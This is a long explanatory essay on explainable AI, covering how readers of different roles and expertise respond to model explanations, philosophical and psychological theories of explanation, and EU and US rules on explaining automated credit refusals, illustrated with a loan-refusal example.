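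In scientific discovery, an explanation can describe the model perfectly and still mislead. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's insurance or activity, but they warn against reading the graphs as causal and recommend checking details like this jump on other samples. The graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where the dataset has no recorded rates, apparently because whoever compiled it entered every normal heart rate as zero. A reader could mistake that flat stretch for a finding about the heart.

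## Does it matter who reads the explanation?

Readers of an explanation, such as the specialists who inspected the pneumonia graphs and the laypeople who priced apartments, can differ in role, knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, and personal traits such as age and personality. In practice, these differences occur together. A bank's engineer has a different job from a loan applicant and also knows more about AI, so a study that only compares the two groups can't show which difference matters.

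Tailoring explanations to different groups of readers helps only when the groups do best with different explanations. Engineers may understand every explanation better than applicants do, but if the same one works best for both groups, the bank could send it to everyone.

### Role

Researchers who group readers often do so by role, such as data scientist, subject expert, end user or regulator. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, reviewed this work and found wide agreement that explanations should suit their audience. They also cite a study in which Brennen asked 60 people with a stake in AI what they wanted from explainable AI. The participants had different ideas of what it was, and the qualities they named ranged from being easy to understand to being open to audit.

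People in different jobs can also read the same number differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes fieldwork in which business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists thought about the kinds of error behind the score. A score of 90% might therefore reassure a bank's analysts, while its data scientists might ask how many of the errors were wrongly refused loans. The paper also cites findings that data scientists may need several explanation tools to get a full picture, while simple explanations are often enough for people new to AI.

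Few studies have directly tested whether a reader's role affects how they respond to an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and lay riders of self-driving cars to find out whether their backgrounds changed how they saw it. Four years later, Ehsan and colleagues still complained that there was little evidence about how groups of users differ. People in different roles also use explanations for different tasks, so a difference that appears to come from role may come from the task instead.

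### Knowledge of the subject

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined how familiarity with a question affects how well people spot wrong answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's IIT engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

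Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether the answer was right. The figures in brackets are rates of false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might find it with time | Could not solve it |
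|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
| Full reasoning | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |
| Argument for the answer | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
| Arguments for and against | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |

People who knew the solution did best without an explanation and everyone else did worst without one, a pattern that would justify tailoring explanations to the reader. Similarly, the summary worked well for people who knew the solution but was the least helpful explanation for those who thought they might find it. Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against. These produced the least false trust among people who were unsure, but the full reasoning did slightly better on both measures among those who couldn't solve the problem.

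The figures for people who knew the solution are uncertain because there were few such participants. The 62% and 77% in that column are consistent with 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13, so two more correct judgments would close the gap. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these results. But they recorded familiarity separately for each problem, which has an advantage over sorting people into novices and experts because the same person could know the solution to one problem and not the next.

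Specialists may also learn more from a visual explanation than other people do. Senoner and colleagues gave factory inspectors heatmaps that highlighted suspicious parts of circuit boards, and the inspectors' accuracy, averaged over good and faulty boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people recruited online a heatmap from that research and six charts about other models. Participants rated their understanding of the circuit-board model lower than their understanding of five of the other six. These ratings aren't comparable with inspection accuracy, but an inspector, unlike most people, probably knows what a highlighted connector should look like.

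### Do readers know what the features mean?

Readers may fail to understand an explanation because they don't know what its features mean. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a refusal letter that cites the applicant's low "income" and "character". Anyone knows what income is, but "character" could be a credit rating, the result of a personality test or a loan officer's opinion. Making the letter shorter or more faithful to the model would not clarify which one it is.

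Rossberg and colleagues developed the Feature Understandability Scale, which lets designers measure this problem before they train a model. They drafted statements from earlier work and revised them with the help of six experts, five laypeople and 89 pilot participants. They then asked 1,440 people to rate three features each, from a set of nine used in medicine, lending and hiring. The final scale has eight statements for numerical features, such as debt, and nine for categorical features, such as cancer stage. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

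Some of the rated statements concern the feature itself, such as "I know what this feature measures", and others concern its connection with the outcome, such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome". For numerical features, the two kinds of rating correlated at only about 0.5, so people can know what a feature is without seeing why a model should use it.

One of the scale's statements is about whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome, which doesn't belong in a measure of understanding. Rossberg and colleagues had rejected a focus-group suggestion to include fairness for that reason. An applicant who knows what a postcode is, but thinks lenders shouldn't use it, would lower the postcode's score. The scale also records how well people think they understand a feature, without testing them. The researchers did not examine how the ratings vary with expertise.

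The same team then tested the scale in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to predict which customers would leave a telecommunications company and which patients smoked. For each model, they took the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. For smoking, this replaced two blood measurements with age and weight. These models were practically as accurate as ones that used the five most informative features. Limiting the models to five features may have reduced accuracy more. On the smoking data, models with all 24 features averaged 83% accuracy, compared with about 75% for either list of five.

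The researchers turned both versions into short written explanations. Sixty people compared the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with better-understood features in 185 of 300 comparisons about telecommunications and 200 of 300 about smoking. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Their average ratings for the two versions differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. A direct comparison can reveal smaller differences, but a refused applicant normally gets only one letter and can't make that comparison.

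### Knowledge of AI

Ehsan and colleagues tested whether an AI background changes how people see the same explanation. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons for them, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence participants had in them, and how willing participants were to give them another chance after a failure.

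The numbers were the most faithful of the three explanations because they were the scores the robots used to choose their moves. A language program produced the reasons, which were plausible. Both groups still ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly.

They did disagree about the other two robots. The online workers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had about twice the workers' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. Participants couldn't rank robots as tied, so these two results may largely reflect a single difference. The students found the numbers less understandable than the plain announcements but thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent, although nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had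 unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the students were more prone to it.

People with an AI background thus misjudged the numbers too, but in a different way. Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe the tools' charts. One possible reason, given in *Sensible AI* (2022), is that people with machine learning experience come to an explanation with fixed expectations and may then rely on it too much or too little.

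Experts may also be harder to satisfy. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts used three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, in a program for building models without writing code. At least 80% of participants completed each task. Novices rated the explanations more highly, while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082). If the groups didn't really differ, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. A study of only 20 people can't settle whether novices and experts differ. The experts' lower ratings might also reflect good judgment, since they may have recognized what the explanations left out.

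Different kinds of experience with AI can have opposite effects on how people respond to an explanation. Participants in the study by Truss and colleagues rated each of the seven charts with and without a text explanation from a large language model. On average, the text raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. People who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust from the text than people who used it less, but people who often used explanation tools gained less trust and less understanding, perhaps because they were already comfortable with such charts. Combining both kinds of experience into one score might have shown no effect of experience.

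These comparisons were exploratory, and the measure of tool use is questionable. In a general online sample, 59% of participants reported using explanation tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for specialist software, so some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

### Age and personality

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found that users' personal characteristics had little effect, although earlier studies had suggested that they matter. Some of those studies had linked gender and education to the explanations people preferred, while another had cautioned against relying on gender. For the 2024 study, the researchers built a system that flagged online comments as toxic and used LIME to highlight the ten most important words in each. The 149 participants spent 20 minutes reviewing its decisions and suggesting corrections,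 then answered 12 questions about how it worked, for a maximum of 15 points. The researchers compared eight characteristics (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) with this score and with people's trust, engagement and ratings of their own understanding.

Only age and openness to new ideas were related to the test score, and participants who were older or more open tended to score lower. A participant 40 years older than another scored about 2.6 points lower on average. Together, age and the personality traits accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. The finding about openness is doubtful, because the researchers used a short questionnaire that measures this trait less reliably than the others. Comparing eight characteristics with four outcomes would also produce one or two significant results by chance, but the result for age is too strong to dismiss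 as one of them.

The study is good evidence that laypeople using the same system don't differ much because of their gender or personality. It didn't test whether role matters, because every participant had the same role. It also doesn't show that knowledge of AI is irrelevant, because nobody rated their experience above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and about 95% rated it between 1 and 4. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the researchers couldn't find out whether older people would have understood a different one better. Nimmo and colleagues call for more research on larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators.

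Their results also cast doubt on most of the other reader studies, because people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014). The experiments with the robots, the no-code program and the text explanations all relied on rankings or ratings, so they may show who likes an explanation or feels confident about it without showing who understands it. Similarly, Truss and colleagues found that people with higher degrees reported gaining more trust from the text than other participants did, but not more understanding.

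### Broad groups or individuals?

People differ greatly in how they rate explanations. When Rossberg and colleagues had participants rate explanations one at a time, consistent differences between people accounted for 55% (telecommunications model) and 80% (smoking model) of the variation that the choice of features didn't explain. These differences mostly reflect some people giving high marks to everything and others giving low marks, so they don't show that everyone needs a personal explanation. The side-by-side choices are better evidence of which explanation suits whom, and individual differences accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those choices.

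The best argument for individual tailoring is a study by Takami and colleagues, which Nimmo and colleagues cite. In a system that recommended learning materials, explanations based on the user's personality were more effective than conventional ones. A student who uses such a system every week might be willing to fill in a personality questionnaire, but someone who will read one refusal letter has little reason to. Designers also don't know how an explanation for an older or more open-minded reader should differ from any other.

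The evidence favours tailoring explanations to broad groups, provided the groups reflect what people need to find out and what they already know. A bank has good reason to write differently for applicants and engineers, since they have different questions and only the engineers would recognize a coded index. Within each group, the bank would do better to test one explanation on typical readers than to write many personal versions. Even the two groups that Ehsan and colleagues chose for their contrasting backgrounds agreed on which of the three explanations was best.

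Knowledge of a particular question or feature is harder to assign to a group because it varies among the group's members. The bank can't tell from an applicant's job title or age whether they know what a debt ratio is, but it could attach a definition to each feature and let applicants open the ones they need.

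## What do philosophy, psychology and law count as an explanation?

Computer scientists can check whether a refusal letter describes the bank's model faithfully, but they can't use the same methods to determine which question the letter should answer, whether the applicant will find the answer sufficient, or whether the bank has met its legal duty. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers study these problems, and a letter can meet one field's standards but fail another's.

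### Deduction from laws

The modern philosophical debate began with a model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they treated an explanation as a logical argument. Its premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise needed to reach the conclusion must be a law of nature. For example, Newton's laws let an astronomer deduce the future position of Mars from its present position and velocity and the masses of Mars and the sun. Hempel thought such an argument lets people understand an event by showing that they had good reason to expect it.

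The refused loan nearly fits this form:

1. The bank refuses every applicant who scores below 60.
2. This applicant scored 52.
3. Therefore the bank refused this applicant.

The first premise, the bank's rule, is more than a coincidence, though it isn't a law of nature. Hempel's example of a coincidence is a school board whose members all happened to be bald in 1964. The fact that they were all bald doesn't explain why any one of them was. The bank's rule is different because it would also have applied to people who never asked for a loan. Hempel never found a satisfactory general test for telling laws from coincidences. Biologists and economists often explain things with generalizations that have exceptions.

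Other philosophers found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but don't explain their conclusions. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and the height explains the length. The same laws let us deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, anyone who knows the loan model's weights, the score and the other four figures can deduce that the applicant owes $20,000, but the score doesn't explain the debt.

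Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant. Similarly, the bank refuses every left-handed applicant who scores below 60, but giving a left-handed applicant that explanation would be misleading. The logic-based methods described earlier, which look for features whose values guarantee an output, share this problem with Hempel's model. They need a further condition, such as keeping the set of features as small as possible, to exclude irrelevant ones.

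### Causes

Salmon first tried to define relevance with probabilities. A factor is relevant to an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability within some group:

P(outcome | group and factor) ≠ P(outcome | group)

The pills fail this test for men, whose chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them. Salmon also dropped Hempel's requirement that a statistical explanation make the outcome highly probable. If a treatment gives patients a 20% chance of a quick recovery, the same facts explain why one patient recovers quickly and why another does not.

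But probabilities alone can't identify causes. If one event causes two others, the statistics can be the same as if the three formed a chain. Salmon later based his account on physical processes. A scuffed baseball carries its scuff through the air, so its flight is a causal process. A moving shadow isn't one, because a change to its edge disappears unless somebody keeps making it. In this account, an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event. Even though nobody could follow it, a full record of a neural network's calculations would be a good candidate for such an explanation.

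The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers more recent theories, including those based on mechanisms and on interventions. James Woodward's interventionist theory connects explanation with information that people could use to change or control an outcome, such as the counterfactual about owing $8,000 less.

Late payments are a harder case, because they lowered the score but removing them would not have reversed the refusal. Whether they belong in the explanation depends on whether the applicant is asking about the score or the refusal.

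### Answers to questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, builds a theory on this kind of dependence. In it, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the fact to explain. The contrast class is the set of alternatives to it, usually unstated. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the person wants. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

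The refused applicant could ask at least four different questions:

| Question | Kind of reason wanted | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me? | A change that would have reversed the decision | You owed $8,000 too much |
| Why did I score 52 rather than the average 62? | Points from each feature | Debt, late payments and a short time at your address cost 19 points, and income and years in your job earned back 9 |
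| Why did the bank refuse me and accept my neighbour? | Differences between two applications | Your neighbour has the same record but less debt |
| Why does debt count against me at all? | Evidence about borrowers | In the bank's past loans, people who owed more defaulted more often |

The last question is about the world as well as the model. A faithful description of the weights would not answer it.

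Some questions should be rejected rather than answered. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) discusses van Fraassen's example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. If John has paresis and his brothers do not, his syphilis explains the difference. But if someone asks why John got it rather than other people with untreated syphilis, medicine has no answer, and van Fraassen would reject the question. A loan applicant's question should also be rejected if it asks why the bank accepted somebody else with identical figures, because the loan model gives identical figures identical scores.

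Once the question is clear, van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.09 and that of each of the other nine to less than 0.001, so it favours the outcome that occurred.

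He compares answers using the example of a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Janet is refused, and two possible explanations are "because Janet is a woman" and that she applied to the history department. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women apply more often to departments that refuse most people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, we learn nothing more about her chances from her sex, so the department is the better answer. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS, described earlier, raised a similar problem.

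### Can anything count as relevant?

Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that even the flagpole example depends on context. A guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over a terrace, and the owner answers that the tower is tall. A maid later tells the guest that the owner killed a woman he loved and built the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first told her he loved her. In the maid's account, the shadow seems to explain the height.

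Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that the owner's wish for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. Both stories then explain an effect by its cause, and they differ only in the question asked.

Kitcher and Salmon's broader objection is that van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) sets out their argument. Suppose someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of "astral influence". A true description of the planets on that date would then count as an explanation. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that, on van Fraassen's theory, "almost anything can explain almost anything".

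Lloyd and Anderson think this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen could reject the question about Kennedy just as Kitcher and Salmon do.

This reply answers the astrology example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it relies mostly on whatever scientists currently accept, and that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true while disagreeing about whether it explains something. Van Fraassen's theory does little to help them settle such disagreements. Kitcher and Salmon also argue that without limits, the theory lets anything count as an explanation, but that adding limits would force van Fraassen to admit that theories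 can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies.

The limit is easier to state for an AI model, because only things that affected an output can explain why the model gave it. Researchers can test whether something had an effect by changing the inputs or inspecting the calculation. The applicant's interests determine whether the letter should mention debt, late payments or both, but they can't make left-handedness relevant if it didn't affect the decision. Faithfulness therefore limits what can count as an explanation of a model, roughly as accepted science limits explanations in van Fraassen's theory.

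The debate also involves two distinct claims. The first is that people's interests determine what they want explained, which Hempel's followers could accept, according to the encyclopedia. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) reports that Hempel himself held that whether an explanation helps someone understand depends on that person's beliefs and abilities. The second claim is that interests still determine whether an answer explains anything, even after the question is completely specified. The loan example supports the first claim but not the second, because each of the applicant's four questions has answers that are right or wrong whoever is asking.

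### What people accept

Psychologists study what people treat as an explanation. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, quoted earlier, brought much of this research to the attention of computer scientists. It supports van Fraassen's point about contrasts. If a program labels a picture as a spider and someone asks why it did not choose "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs instead of six. The answer needn't describe the spider's other features.

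According to Miller, when people pick one or two causes from many, they favour unusual circumstances and deliberate actions. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "people like you default 30% of the time" would be a poor explanation unless the bank also said why they default. Explaining is also social, because the speaker takes account of what the listener already knows and the listener can ask follow-up questions. A printed refusal letter allows neither unless the applicant can also phone the bank.

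Most of the experiments behind these findings concerned everyday events and other people's behaviour, so they suggest what people expect from software but did not test this directly. Expectations may also differ from needs, as the self-driving car study by Omeiza and colleagues suggested. An auditor looking for discrimination, for example, would need more than the one or two causes that people like to hear.

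Some preferences seem to be widely shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that rely on stable relationships, which continue to hold when circumstances change. In experiments by Lien and Cheng, people preferred to describe a cause at the level of detail that made the biggest difference to the probability of the effect. In both cases, people preferred explanations for properties of the relationship between cause and effect, the sort Hempel and Salmon were looking for, rather than because of quirks of a particular audience.

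### The gist and the details

Broniatowski (2021) uses psychology to separate interpretability from explainability in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report starts from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact details, while the gist keeps the simple meaning, such as "some risk" or "no risk". People prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still distinguishes their options.

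For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation is what the output means for a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. Explanations in this sense suit developers who need to fix a system, while most users want interpretations.

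The report illustrates the difference between an explanation and an interpretation with an algorithm that rejects a person's application to rent a home. An explanation would list the model's coefficients, apply them to the applicant's data and show that the result falls below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, which also suggests what they could do about it.

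The distinction is useful but hard to apply, as the example shows. Broniatowski adds that a human explaining the rejection might also say that the applicant has no rental history, and calls this a causal explanation. The same sentence can therefore be an interpretation or an explanation, though Miller would call it an explanation in either case.

A gist can also leave out something important. In a medical example, a model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial, and Broniatowski interprets this as a "virtually nil" chance that antibiotics will help. But at that probability, one in every ten to twenty such patients would have a bacterial infection. The report acknowledges that a doctor might decide from the same estimate that it is better to be safe than sorry, and prescribe the drug. Each gist combines the probability with a judgment about how much the possible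 harms matter, so whoever writes the gist partly makes the decision for the reader.

### When does an explanation feel complete?

People judge some explanations to be more complete than others, even though they could always ask for more detail. Korman and Khemlani's *New theory on explanatory completeness* attributes this to how people picture causes and effects. If A causes B and B causes C, people can combine both links into a single mental model. If A causes X and B causes C, nothing connects the two links, so people must keep several possible arrangements in mind. Korman and Khemlani predicted that explanations with such a gap would seem less complete.

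Their announcement of the work mentions five studies, while the paper's abstract describes four experiments. Participants read causal descriptions with and without gaps. In some tasks they answered direct questions about completeness, and other tasks measured it indirectly. Across the studies, people preferred the descriptions that formed a single model.

A related paper, *How people detect incomplete explanations*, tests a theory that predicts people will rate a causal chain as more complete than an explanation in which one cause has two effects or two causes share one effect. The results of two experiments supported this prediction.

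This sense of completeness can conflict with all the technical ones. The loan table lists five causes of one effect, the score. A chain would be "your debt lowered your score, and the low score led to the refusal". If the theory applies to refusal letters, which the experiments did not test, applicants may find the chain more complete than the table, even though it leaves out four of the five features. A bank that chose its letters by asking customers whether they felt complete could therefore end up telling them less.

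The theory also suggests a simple improvement. When a letter lists "debt" and "late payments" and then announces a refusal, readers have to guess how these are connected. Adding one sentence to explain that both lowered a score that had to reach 60 would make the connection clear.

### What must a European lender disclose?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)). For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

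The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled much of the disagreement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information, or at least to justify withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

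The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data the company used and how. The customer is entitled to this explanation so that they can challenge the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, as well as sufficient for that purpose.

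In a passage quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges rule out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step as sufficient explanations. So a printout of a neural network's weights, which Kulesza and colleagues would call complete, does not count as an explanation in EU law. The loan model's formula is shorter and easier to follow, but the bank would still be wise to show how the model used the applicant's own figures.

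The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It presented this kind of counterfactual explanation as one suitable method, not as a requirement. The sentence about $8,000 of debt might not be enough alone, because it omits the bank's use of income, late payments and two other facts.

Companies often object that their models are trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not impose a blanket rule excluding access to trade secrets. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw its members' attention to the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

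The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a second right. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who had consulted a score.

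Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the category on which Article 86 depends. An applicant refused by a fully automated system in late 2026 can more safely rely on the GDPR, which the Court has already interpreted.

### What must an American lender disclose?

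American law requires a shorter explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, or to tell them that they can request these. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the regulation by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

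The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. This requirement puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender that used a post-hoc method to find its reasons would break the rule if the method identified a feature the model had not used.

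But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may cite "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the period was too short. An applicant could then be unsure whether a longer or shorter residence would have helped.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

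The first comparison produces the contributions in the loan table. For the second, suppose that, on average, the people who barely passed owe $7,000, earn $45,000, have three late payments, and have spent five years in their job and six at their address. The model gives those averages 60.5 points.

| Feature | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with people who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
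| Debt | −12 | −13 |
| Income | +6 | +3.5 |
| Late payments | −5 | 0 |
| Years in job | +3 | +3 |
| Years at address | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −10 | −8.5 |

With the first method, the bank's reasons would be debt, late payments and length of residence. With the second, the bank would leave out late payments, because the people who barely passed had just as many. Both lists are faithful to the model, and the commentary allows either method. As van Fraassen would expect, the lists answer different questions. The first explains why the applicant did worse than applicants in general, and the second explains why they did worse than people who only just succeeded. The bank doesn't have to say in the notice which question it chose.

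Both methods in the rule for lenders select the factors on which the applicant compares worst with some normal group. Miller found that people select unusual causes in much the same way in ordinary conversation.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but kept the notice requirements. NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes that took effect on 21 July. None concerns the reasons that lenders must give, but one affects what applicants can do with them. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group more than others. An applicant who learned that length of residence counted might once have used that to start a complaint that the bank's model disadvantages recent immigrants. The new rule makes that complaint harder to bring under this Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending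 Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* quotes a former CFPB official who calls the change an invitation to discriminate and expects that courts may reject it.

### Five letters about one refusal

The bank could describe the same decision in five ways, all consistent with its model. The table shows how each field's standard applies to these descriptions. The legal entries are judgments about how the rules would probably apply, since no court has ruled on these letters.

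| Letter | Hempel | Miller's findings | EU law (GDPR) | US law (Regulation B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You scored 52, and we refuse everyone below 60." | Yes | No, it invites another "why?" | No, it doesn't show which data counted | No |
| The model's six numbers and the applicant's data | Yes, with the passing score | No, it selects nothing | Doubtful | Doubtful, it doesn't single out the main reasons |
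| "Debt, late payments, length of residence." | No, it contains no rule | Partly, it selects but draws no contrast | Doubtful, it doesn't show how they counted | Yes |
| "We would have accepted you with $8,000 less debt." | No, the rule is missing | Yes | Useful, but probably not enough | Doubtful, it omits late payments |
| "You owe too much to borrow more safely." | No | Yes, as a short cause | No | Doubtful, for the same reason |

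Disagreement is sharpest over the first letter. It is a valid deduction from true premises, one of which is a rule without exceptions, so it has the form Hempel wanted. But it is insufficient under the American rule, Regulation B, which specifically rejects a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The third letter satisfies Regulation B, but no one could deduce the refusal from it.

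The last letter replaces a fact about the model with a claim about the applicant's finances, though it would please many readers and Broniatowski might call it a good interpretation. The model has no threshold for safe borrowing, and someone with the same debt and a much higher income would have got the loan.

For a model this small, the bank could satisfy most of these standards in one letter. It could list the five facts it used, state that debt, late payments and a short time at the address lowered the score by 12, 5 and 2 points compared with the average applicant, give the score and the passing mark, and end with the $8,000. That would take four or five sentences. An appendix with the weights would satisfy Hempel too. A bank with a large neural network could send a letter that looks the same, but it would have to estimate the points with a post-hoc method. Whether the letter met the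 American requirement to name the factors "actually considered" would depend on how faithful that method was to the model.

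## Can one definition include the user and the purpose?

The five refusal letters describe the same model, but which of them counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. Some researchers have responded by including the user in the definition. Leblanc defines a model's interpretability on a given task as the degree to which a given person, the "judge", can understand how the model decides by considering the model alone. This definition does not include a way to test the judge's understanding. Two recent proposals are more formal, and one of them also includes the purpose.

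### Audience, language and purpose

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. They call a model explainable if it has at least one explanation that is accurate, that the audience can understand and that achieves the purpose. Their test has four steps:

1. Draw the model as a network of inputs, calculations and outputs, and split it into parts.
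2. Attach a note to each part, with a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence that the hypothesis is true.
3. Write similar notes on how the parts combine.
4. Check that the notes cover every part and every combination, up to the whole model.

One of their examples is the model y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1.

| Part | Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From x₁ to y | Each extra unit of x₁ adds 2 | The weight is 2 |
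| From x₂ to y | Each extra unit of x₂ adds 3 | The weight is 3 |
| The combination | The two contributions add up, on top of a fixed 1 | The formula contains only this sum |

The notes cover both inputs, the output and the only combination, so the model passes. The bank's loan model would pass in the same way, with five notes on features and a sixth on the sum.

Separating the hypothesis from the evidence lets one explanation serve several readers. Merry and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers calm performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. The evidence may be a mathematical proof or an experiment, such as removing part of a model and seeing how the output changes, as long as the audience accepts the method.

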